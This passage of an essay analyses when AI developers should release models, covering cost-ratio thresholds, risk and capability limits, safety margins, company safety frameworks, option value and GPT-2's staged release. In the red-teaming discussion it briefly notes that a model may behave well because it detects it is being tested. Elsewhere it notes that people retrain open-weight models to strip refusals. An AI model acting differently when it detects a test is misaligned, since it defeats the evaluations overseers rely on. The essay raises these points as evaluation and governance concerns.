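If the right-hand side of the condition is small enough, the cutoff is so low that practically every model scores above it, and the developer should withhold the model regardless of its test result. Kaivanto identifies this case with the weak precautionary principle. If the right-hand side is large enough, practically every model scores below the cutoff and the developer should release, which is the weak innovation principle. Between these extremes, the evidence could change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

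Unless one of the errors is infinitely bad, some score would always reverse the decision, so the extremes of always withholding and always releasing have to be defined with a tolerance. Suppose the developer stops consulting the test once fewer than 1% of harmless models would pass it. With a prior of 10% and a separation of 1, this happens when a mistaken release is about 150 times as bad as a mistaken withholding. The ratio rises to about 7,000 with a separation of 2, and falls to about 15 with a very poor test, whose separation is 0.2. So a developer that accepts the ratio of 20 and has only the very poor test should withhold without running it. The prior matters too. With a ratio of 20 and a separation of 1, fewer than 1% of harmful models would fail the test if the prior were below about 0.3%, and the developer might as well release.

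Kaivanto points out that a serious danger therefore doesn't automatically justify withholding a model, because the case may still fall in the middle range. How long a developer in that range should wait is less clear, because the basic calculation covers only a single date. Kaivanto has to add the value of learning by delay as an extra loss from mistaken release.

### Why sandboxes suit some products

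A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which a regulator lets a firm offer a new product to real customers on a small scale, under supervision and for a limited time, usually about six months. Britain's financial regulator popularised the term in 2016, and its medicines regulator opened a sandbox for AI medical devices in 2024. Kaivanto uses the same formula to explain the appeal of sandboxes. A small trial limits the damage a mistaken release can do, which keeps the case in the middle range while the firm and the regulator find out how much harm the mistakes would do. For a program that reads X-rays, they could list most of those mistakes in advance, such as missed tumours and needless biopsies.

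Kaivanto argues that this approach doesn't work for general-purpose models, because nobody can list everything that careless, well-behaved and malicious users will do with one, or therefore work out the four costs. Such models also cross borders easily, since people can run some of them on their own machines. AEI, like Howell, would regulate specific applications instead.

This seems right about a model released for every purpose, but a developer can narrow the purposes. Trusted access for network defenders is close to a sandbox for one application, with vetted users and consequences that somebody could at least try to estimate. The developer would learn a good deal from it about how defenders use the model to find flaws, but very little about how a fraudster might use the same model to imitate a voice.

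### Where the probabilities come from

The prior of 10% in the example is invented. A doctor can estimate the prior probability of a disease from the records of similar patients, but nobody has measured the net effects of a large group of released models. The probability also depends on the safeguards and the release channel, so a figure for a hosted service would be wrong for open weights.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the most careful attempts so far to supply such numbers. They divided AI-assisted cyberattacks into nine scenarios and estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and estimated again. They disagreed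 much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, and their estimates of quantities diverged further as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts, but the human experts estimated a larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible given how little data they had. Attackers, for instance, don't publish their failures. Surveys don't supply the missing data either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports estimates from 272 experts of the likelihood of catastrophic harm from various AI risks by 2030, but one of its categories combines malware with biological and nuclear weapons. An estimate for that category may help a government set priorities,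 but it can't serve as the prior for one company's coding model.

A developer can at least check how much its ignorance matters. The table keeps the cost ratio at 20 and varies the prior.

| Prior probability of harm | Separation | Cutoff | Share of harmful models withheld | Share of harmless models withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.10 | 14% | 2% |
| 10% | 1 | −0.30 | 90% | 62% |
| 30% | 1 | −1.65 | over 99% | 95% |
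| 1% | 2 | 1.80 | 58% | 4% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.60 | 92% | 27% |
| 30% | 2 | −0.07 | 98% | 53% |

With the weaker test, a developer that cannot choose between 1% and 30% gets almost no guidance from the formula, because it would release nearly everything under one figure and nearly nothing under the other. The better test narrows the range but still leaves a lot to disagree about. A developer that cannot give even a rough range needs a rule that doesn't use probabilities, such as maximin.

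The separation is also uncertain, because measuring it requires models already known to be harmful or harmless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same rule for weighing the two kinds of error to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. In Kaur's example, a test with no harmful answers would justify release only if an unsafe model were at most 0.45 times as likely as an acceptable one to produce that result. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, and an acceptable model does so half as often, Kaur's formula requires about 160 prompts without a harmful answer. If the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 10,000, and the acceptable model's is still half that, the formula requires about 16,000. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts.

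Skilled testers can separate unsafe models from acceptable ones better than a long list of prompts can. If a team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, then by Kaur's reasoning a single failed attempt is strong enough evidence to release the model in the example. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure is much weaker evidence, even though it still breaks 90% of unsafe ones. Developers almost never report these rates. The evidence is weaker still if a model behaves well because it has detected the test. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) also warns of growing bias and later detection if developers don't improve their tests as models become more capable. A test may therefore work less well on this year's models than results from last year's suggest.

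### Whether the costs are comparable

To arrive at a ratio of 20, someone has to measure a pensioner's stolen savings and a patient's lost voice on the same scale. Some people refuse to make such comparisons for their "protected values", which Kaivanto discusses and which they will not trade for any amount of something else. A person who holds fair elections as a protected value treats releasing a model that might corrupt one as infinitely bad and so would always withhold it, while a person who feels the same about the freedom to innovate would always release it.

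Kaivanto excludes infinite costs because they make any trade-off impossible. That is reasonable for fraud, where courts and insurers routinely put prices on losses. It is harder to accept for persuasion, where much of the public argument is about whether anyone should make such trade-offs at all.

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. Kaivanto counts those of society as a whole. A company loses sales when it withholds a model, but most of the harm from a bad release falls on strangers. If the company counted only a tenth of that harm, its ratio would fall from 20 to 2. With the weaker test, it would then withhold 16% of harmful models instead of 90%, even though its arithmetic would be correct. A company that tests its own models may also be tempted to design tests that are easy to pass, and Kaivanto notes that researchers who are not independent can reduce the separation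 by gaming the research.

### Heavy tails

The formula uses an average, R₁, for the loss from a mistaken release. This average can mislead when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 mistaken releases cause a loss of 10 units and one causes a loss of 10,000. The true average is about 20, but a developer's record of 300 past mistakes would probably have no 10,000-unit loss in it, so the developer would put the average at 10. If the rare loss were 100,000 units instead, the true average would be about 110, and the record would most likely look the same. With the weaker test and a prior of 10%, a developer would withhold 35% of harmless models if it used an average of 10, 62% at 20, and 98% at 110.

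Murray and colleagues think the damage from cyberattacks probably has a tail of this kind. Their human experts' estimates of total risk also became more heavy-tailed as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues asked about average harm, and they acknowledge that people find it hard to judge extreme events by intuition.

The tail may even be so heavy that no finite average exists. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews such cases and finds that many standard methods become inappropriate. In the release formula, an infinite R₁ would mean withholding every model with any chance of being harmful. But losses from withholding may also have a heavy tail, for example if attackers shut down a country's hospitals through a flaw that the model could have helped repair. If average losses are infinite on both sides, the formula gives no answer. Actual losses are finite,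 since there is only so much to destroy, but then the average depends heavily on a guess about the worst case.

There is little direct evidence on whether losses from AI misuse are heavy-tailed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, warns that they could become so if developers and others make little effort to control extreme risks. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) presents a toy model in which losses jump once a system passes a critical point, but the model assumes the heavy tail. Heavy-tailed losses are plausible for code because the same flaw can exist on millions of machines. Most thefts with a cloned voice are limited by what the victim can pay, so better reporting might produce a usable average loss. Persuasion may have mostly small effects and, very rarely, cause a political disaster whose harm nobody knows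 how to express in money.

Even without estimating the worst loss a mistaken release could cause, a developer can also reduce it by admitting fewer users, watching for attacks and keeping the power to shut the service down. If it releases the weights openly, it gives up those limits, so its decision depends much more on how large that loss could be, which it doesn't know.

### Disagreement about the ratio

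Kaivanto expects interest groups to dispute how bad each error is even when the data are good, and the dispute is worst when people don't trust the tests. Someone who thinks the separation is 0 believes that test scores can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, so their decision depends only on the prior and on how bad they think each error is. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10%, the break-even ratio is 9. A director with this view of the tests would release every model if they thought a mistaken release was 8 times as bad as a mistaken withholding, and withhold every model if they thought it was 10 times as bad. Kaivanto predicts that society will polarise in this way even if nobody holds protected values.

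If both directors trusted a test with a separation of 2, they would disagree only about models scoring between 0.95 and 1.06, or roughly 3% of them. But even with a test this good, directors with ratios of 5 and 100 would disagree about nearly half of the harmless models.

The company need not choose one ratio before calculating. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, uses the same kind of threshold and reports results for seven ratios between 0.1 and 9. A developer could do the same, or publish the ratio at which its decision would change. For example, with a prior of 10% and a separation of 2, a model that scores 0 is worth releasing for anyone who thinks a mistaken release is less than about 66 times as bad as a mistaken withholding. A director who objected would have to argue that the true ratio is higher than 66, or that the prior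 or the test is wrong.

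## What a release threshold measures and how much margin it needs

The danger score in that calculation could be any number that tends to rise with the harm a release would do. In practice, governments and developers measure the computing power used to train the model, test what the model can do, or estimate the harm itself.

### Computing power, capability and risk

Computing power is the easiest quantity to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must then test it for dangers and report serious incidents. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government at 10²⁶. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it doesn't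 measure the model's safeguards or who uses it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. One example is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Measured ability is a better proxy for harm than computing power is, but it doesn't account for how many people want to attack, what they would target or how well those targets can resist. If hospitals repaired their software, a model that finds software flaws would become less dangerous to them, but its test score would stay the same.

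A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. Other dangerous industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators regard a plant's yearly risk of killing any given member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use a pair of limits like this. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A comparable limit for a coding model might be that its release must not raise the yearly chance of criminals causing $1 billion of damage by more than one percentage point.

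### The case for risk limits, and its weak point

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk is the right thing for a threshold to measure because it is what the public cares about. Risk also puts different dangers on one scale. A company that sets its thresholds by capability alone might not notice that it allows ten times as much expected harm from code as from voice cloning. Fixing a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has measured is acceptable.

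Murray and colleagues found too little data for a reliable estimate of the risk. Companies know their models but know less than governments about the attackers. A firm limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Even with good estimates, somebody would have to choose the limit, and other industries have no agreed figure to copy. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

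They therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk it will accept, then works out how an attack would unfold and how capable a model would have to be to push the risk over the limit. That level of capability becomes the threshold, and the company relies mostly on it when assessing a new model. A risk estimate can also inform the decision directly, but as one consideration among several. For instance, exceeding the limit might oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

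An estimate too poor to decide a release can still be worth using to set a threshold, partly because a company can set the threshold months before it has a finished model and waiting customers. Setting it early doesn't make the threshold any more accurate than the estimate behind it, but it lets outsiders criticise the reasoning while there is still time to change it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies' capability thresholds show that harm is possible but often leave out how likely it is, which makes it hard to justify one set of safeguards over another. The law doesn't require companies to estimate that likelihood. The European code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to define risk tiers by capability but makes risk estimates optional, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*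 (2025) by the evaluation organisation METR. California's law on frontier AI likewise asks for thresholds that identify dangerous capabilities.

Estimation methods have improved somewhat, as the nine cyberattack scenarios of Murray and colleagues show. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones that lead to it. For phishing, where an attacker sends a fake message to steal a password, the events might be that the model writes a convincing message, that a spam filter lets it through and that the recipient clicks. If a new trial shows that more people click, the developer changes that probability and recalculates the rest. The network can't fill in missing probabilities, but it helps the developer find out which of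 them matters most.

### From a test result to a decision

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind, is based on "critical capability levels". Each is the lowest level of ability at which a model without safeguards could provide a way to cause severe harm. The framework sets one for cyberattack and an exploratory one for harmful manipulation, but none for impersonation.

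Before a new model's first release outside the company, Google runs early warning tests to see how close it is to each critical level. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level. The gap is a safety margin in case a later version reaches the critical level before the next round of tests. If models are improving too quickly for this margin, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff examine how near it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.

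If the model has reached the critical level itself, Google adds safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks, and tests how well they hold up. It then assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that this risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body decides whether to accept it. A model that has reached none of the levels needs no safety case, so whether one gets written depends heavily on the early warning tests. Google may postpone the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, which allows it to release a model in stages.

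The standard for an acceptable residual risk is less clear. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model, how often people have tried similar misuse, and what other public models can already do. It gives no number and acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach to severe risks, and its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets Californian and European law. The severe harms covered by the 2026 framework include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident.

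A threshold based on a "single incident" works for a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a country, but poorly for impersonation. A million frauds with cloned voices, at $2,000 each, would cost the victims $2 billion without any one incident coming near the threshold. A manipulated election might cause no deaths and no measurable financial loss. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a severe risk, but has no tiers for it and prefers to address it by monitoring after release.

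OpenAI first tests for a capability with evaluations that can be run on many models, and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. A high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed it, though a low one can help to rule that out. The company then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to make the model do dangerous things, and comes to what it calls a "holistic judgment". When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as if it had, even without direct evidence.

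This amounts to a very low cutoff, which is reasonable here because crossing a threshold triggers stronger safeguards rather than a ban. If OpenAI applies them wrongly, some users get refusals they didn't deserve. A company that permanently withheld every model it couldn't clear would be close to the super-strong precautionary principle.

If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. It allows for "appropriate safety margins" in that decision and records the conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. But it doesn't publish the size of the margin or the probability of a $1 billion incident that it would accept. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, and OpenAI has published only the severity.

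### Why a test gives a lower bound

Krueger's point that tests can show danger but not safety applies to each individual ability. A failed test shows only that the model did not do the task on that occasion, with those instructions and tools. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

Suppose a model produces working attack code once in every 50 attempts. A tester who lets it try ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed. A criminal may need working code only once, and will almost certainly get it by running the model 1,000 times.

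Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers also tend to give a model less computing time and weaker tools than it will have later. Much of what a model can do depends on its scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets it search files, run programs and try again after a mistake. Users keep improving this software for months after a release. Google tries to test with the kind of tools that people are likely to build. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted only seven of 12 companies whose policies covered drawing out a model's full abilities in testing. The problem is worse for models with open weights, because attackers can also retrain them.

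An estimate of risk can still be too high, even if tests understate what the model can do. A practice network may have no staff watching for intruders, so a model that breaks into it might fail against a real company. Ziosi and colleagues find that it is difficult to predict real harm from test results in general. A developer may well underestimate what its model can do and overestimate how much damage will follow, and it needs a margin because it can't tell which error is larger.

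### How large a margin

Suppose a developer sets a limit of 1% on the yearly chance that somebody uses its coding model to cause $1 billion of damage. It expects 20 serious attempts a year. It thinks each has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, that an attacker who does get past them has a 20% chance of carrying out the attack, and that 1% of successful attacks would cost $1 billion. Then:

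20 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002

That is 0.2% a year, a fifth of the limit. (Strictly, it is the average number of such attacks a year, but for numbers this small that is nearly the same as the probability of an attack.) The developer guessed most of the figures, so a margin of five may not cover the errors. If the last three figures are each three times too low, the result is 27 times as high, at 5.4%, which is more than five times the limit.

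| Case | Safeguards fail | Attack succeeds | Success costs $1 billion | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 5% | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| All three figures 1.7 times as high | 8.5% | 34% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| All three figures tripled | 15% | 60% | 3% | 5.4% |
| Better safeguards, then all three tripled | 2.7% | 60% | 3% | 1.0% |

Errors of only about 70% in each figure would use up the margin. The number of attempts could also be wrong, and Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed most about this kind of quantity. If the number of attempts also tripled, the chance of at least one $1 billion attack in a year would be about 15%.

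Tripling all three figures at once may be too pessimistic, since unrelated errors partly cancel out. Suppose each figure has a 1 in 20 chance of being more than three times too low, and is just as likely to be too high by the same factor. If the errors are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the true risk is above about 1.3%, which is still over the limit but much closer to it than 5.4%. But the errors may not be independent. A developer that underestimates the attackers' skill will probably be too optimistic about both its safeguards and the attackers' chance of success. On these assumptions, the developer needs a margin of between 7 and 27, but its current margin is only 5.

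The developer can increase its margin by improving the factors it controls. To stay within the limit even if all three figures triple, it would need safeguards that fail about 0.9% of the time instead of 5%. Alternatively, it could offer the model only through trusted access, if vetting users would cut serious attempts from 20 a year to three. Both options would also burden honest users.

Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit, for example, allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be 100 times as rare. By the same reasoning, a developer could accept a fairly small margin for a hosted voice-cloning service, where it can monitor losses and tighten the checks, but should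 want a much larger one before publishing the weights of a model that finds software flaws.

### One capability or all of them

Companies usually assess a model one capability at a time and respond to each threshold it crosses. This works well for choosing safeguards, because a filter for attack code does nothing about cloned voices, but less well for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable. A model might carry a 0.7% yearly risk of a disastrous cyberattack, 0.6% of a disastrous fraud and 0.5% of some other disaster of the same size. Each risk is below a 1% limit, but together they come to about 1.8%.

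American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the sum of the old ones. Koessler and colleagues explain that a limit covering fewer dangers should be stricter. A developer can therefore keep separate limits for code, impersonation and persuasion, provided it sets each one low enough for the total risk to be tolerable.

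When an attacker uses several capabilities in one attack, the model's effects on each step multiply rather than add. A thief might imitate a director's voice, persuade an employee to hand over a password, and then use the model's code to get into the company's accounts. Suppose that without the model each step has a 20% chance of success, so the whole attack works 0.8% of the time. If the model doubled the chance of success at one step, that figure would rise to 1.6%, and if it doubled the chance at all three, to 6.4%. Three teams testing one capability each would report that the model doubles an attacker's chances, although it makes the whole attack eight times as likely to succeed.

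Meta comes closer to assessing a combination. Jackson and colleagues report that its framework starts from harmful outcomes, one of which is widespread economic damage from long-running scams. In this scenario, a model wins the victim's trust, works across several platforms, evades detection and moves the money. But there are a great many possible combinations, and Ziosi and colleagues list interactions between risks among the unsolved problems.

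The combined risk seems the right basis for the release decision, above all for open weights, because a developer can't publish the weights for one capability and withhold the others. With a hosted service, it can switch off voice cloning and leave the coding tools available. In either case, the developer would have to judge persuasion separately, because its worst harms are so hard to express in money. The developer should also add up the benefits, since a model with three useful skills has more to offer than a model with one.

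### Firm limits and flexible judgement

In December 2025 the organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

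The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI got 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so every company could have scored higher by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. All 12 did badly on stating how much risk they would accept, and none expressed it as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, without specifying how likely that would have to be. Its 2026 threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion is far lower but also lacks a probability.

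The study measures what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. A company could also score well for having a threshold, even if that threshold is much too high. The scoring needed judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Google and OpenAI were scored on documents older than their 2026 ones. Even so, Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can check them.

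Defenders of flexible judgement have several replies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft prefers thresholds in words to numerical ones because they offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and Stelling and colleagues cite its new policy for the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If crossing a threshold means halting a product, testers are under pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it.

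That last argument is serious, and Koessler and colleagues have the same worry about risk limits. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be appropriate if a framework mainly exists to help a company learn. But a flexible framework is a poor basis for holding the company to account, because outsiders can't tell whether a change reflects better knowledge or a wish to release something. One of Google's thresholds gave a doubling in the speed of AI development as an example. In 2025 Google replaced it with one that refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change. Anthropic at least published its reasons at length.

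Most arguments for flexibility are about how to test a model and which safeguards to use, where methods change every few months. They are weaker reasons for not saying how much risk is too much. The developer in the example could publish its 1% limit and the margin it wants before it has a model to release, and still revise its 5% figure for failed safeguards whenever it learned something new.

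## Irreversible release and the value of waiting

Revising an estimate helps only if the developer can still act on it, and the developer can do little once it has published the weights. Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, starting with decisions about forests, and found that keeping a decision open has a value that a simple cost-benefit comparison leaves out.

### Option value

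In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher asked when someone should develop a piece of wild land, for instance by felling an old redwood forest. The owner can postpone felling the forest but can't undo it. An owner who expects to learn more about what the forest is worth therefore gives up the chance to use that knowledge by felling it now. Arrow and Fisher called the value of this chance quasi-option value, now often shortened to option value, and argued that the owner should count its loss against felling. Henry independently reached much the same result in 1974, and also showed that people who simplify a decision by replacing an uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible step too often.

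Unlike maximin, the argument holds even for a risk-neutral person, who considers a 10% chance of losing 100 just as bad as a certain loss of 10.

Suppose a model would be worth 10 units a year to its users for two years. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case publishing the weights would do 150 units of damage. After one year the developer will know whether the model is harmful. A hosted service would bring the same benefits, and a harmful model would do 50 units of damage in the first year before the developer withdrew it.

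| Choice | Model is harmless (90%) | Model is harmful (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Wait a year, then publish if harmless | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Host the model now, withdraw it if harmful | 20 | 10 − 50 = −40 | 14 |

Waiting a year is worth 9, compared with 5 for publishing now and 0 for never publishing. A director who compared only the last two options would vote to publish now. All of the value of waiting comes from what the developer expects to learn during the year. If it learned nothing, it would face the same 10% risk with only one year of benefit left. Publishing then would be worth an average of 10 − 15 = −5, so the developer would do better not to publish at all.

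Publishing at once would be worth more than waiting if the chance of harm were below about 7%, and worth less than never publishing if that chance were above about 13%. Between those figures, publishing at once would be better than never publishing but worse than waiting, so the director's comparison gives the wrong answer.

Hosting the model is better than publishing its weights or waiting to release it. Users get the model in the first year instead of having to wait, and the developer can still stop most of the damage, which it couldn't do after publishing the weights.

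The example treats open weights as no more useful than a hosted service, which people who value privacy and the freedom to adapt a model would dispute. Suppose open weights are worth 12 a year instead of 10. Publishing at once is then worth 24 − 15 = 9. The best plan is to host the model for a year and publish the weights if it proves harmless, which is worth 10 − 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8. Publishing at once is the better choice only if open weights are worth more than about 18 a year, nearly twice as much as the hosted service.

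### What the result depends on

Hosting beats waiting in the example only because the damage before withdrawal is limited. If that damage were more than 100 units, the developer should wait. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done, and with a model that finds software flaws, one attack on a hospital network might do most of the damage before anyone at the company noticed. For such a model, trusted access may be the better first step, since it reduces the damage that can happen in the first year. Voice-cloning fraud usually harms one victim at a time, so a developer that watches for it has a better chance of withdrawing the model in time.

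Withdrawal also has to stop most of the damage, even though users keep what they have already obtained from the model. And the developer has to be willing to withdraw the model, which is harder once paying customers depend on the service.

For waiting to help, the developer must also control when the public gets the capability. If a competitor will publish an equally able model next month, the developer can't prevent the 150 units of damage by waiting.

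Finally, the losses from waiting can also be permanent. Users never recover the 10 units they lose in the first year, and a patient who loses the ability to speak during that year may have missed the chance to record a voice good enough to clone. The example includes this loss, but someone who thinks it is larger than 10 units will be less willing to wait.

### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman applied similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one, and firms in many sectors decide when to switch. The new technology may turn out to allow disastrous misuse. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's productivity, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

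The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely it is that a disaster is coming. If *p* is the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes disasters at a rate of *r* a year, then after *t* years without one the probability has fallen to

*p* × e^(−*rt*) / (1 − *p* + *p* × e^(−*rt*))

Suppose *p* is 10% and a dangerous technology would take two years on average to cause its first disaster, so that *r* is 0.5. The probability that the technology is dangerous falls to 6.3% after one year without a disaster, 2.4% after three and 0.9% after five.

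Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. Sectors where misuse would do the most damage should generally wait longest. When the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, since a more powerful technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly because much of the damage falls on other people. A uniform rule for all sectors helps, but generally can't produce the best pattern of adoption because misuse would be more dangerous in some sectors than in others.

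The developer of a single model can stage its release by use or group of users, rather than by sector. It could offer voice cloning to speech clinics and a tool for finding software flaws to software maintainers before offering either to the public. It can't do this if it releases the model's weights openly, because every user then gets every ability at once.

### Harms that only release reveals

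The main objection to waiting is that a developer may learn very little about misuse from a model that nobody outside the company can misuse. A year without a disaster is reassuring only if people were using the technology in ways that could have caused one. Supporters of permissionless innovation similarly argue that it is hard to learn a technology's benefits before people can use it.

In the two-year example, suppose a year of internal testing would expose a harmful model only half the time, and the developer publishes the weights if the tests find nothing. Waiting is then worth 2, compared with 5 for publishing at once. Waiting would be the better choice only if the tests caught more than about 71% of harmful models. A developer that holds back a model should therefore be able to say what it expects to find out, and how.

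Staged release is a partial answer, because a developer that gives a model to a few users, then to more, learns from real use while it can still limit the damage. In the example, hosting remains the best choice even if the developer never notices the harm. If a harmful model ran for both years and did 50 units of damage in each, hosting would still be worth 20 − 10 = 10.

People's use of a hosted model is a poor guide to how they would use its weights. Customers who have passed an identity check probably include few criminals, and a criminal who knows that the developer keeps records may go elsewhere. People also routinely retrain open-weight models to remove their refusals, which users of a hosted service cannot do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of these altered models were available on Hugging Face in 2025. They warn that the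 dangers of open weights may become clear only after a major misuse.

A developer can fill some of this gap by attacking its own model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it delayed the launch for more safety tests and deliberately retrained the model to perform malicious tasks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tampering tests because, unlike ordinary ones, they give some idea of the most that attackers could get out of a model. A developer still can't learn from these tests how many people will do the same, or whom they will attack. The harm from persuasion might remain unknown even after wide release, because nobody may be able to trace a change in public opinion to a model.

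### GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known attempt to release a model in stages and learn between them. GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it, in prose that was unusually fluent for its time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, but in February OpenAI published only a small version with 124 million.

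According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some researchers thought withholding the full model was a wise precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Critics also complained that outsiders couldn't check how dangerous the model was without having it.

In May, OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" and published a version with 355 million parameters. It shared larger versions privately with research partners. In June, its policy director, Jack Clark, told the US Congress that the approach was a prototype for responsible norms. OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters in August, with a report on what it had learned in six months, and the full model in November.

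| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from surveys by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University. Readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public, which gave OpenAI a reason to go ahead with the last stage. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but thought this rate too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. In its November announcement, the company wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

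That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the nine months, and a propagandist who used one well would have had no reason to reveal it. The surveys were better evidence because they measured something specific about the next version before OpenAI published it.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy of the full model in June and planned to publish it, but decided against this after talking with OpenAI and others. Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy in August, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that their work was easy to repeat and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text.

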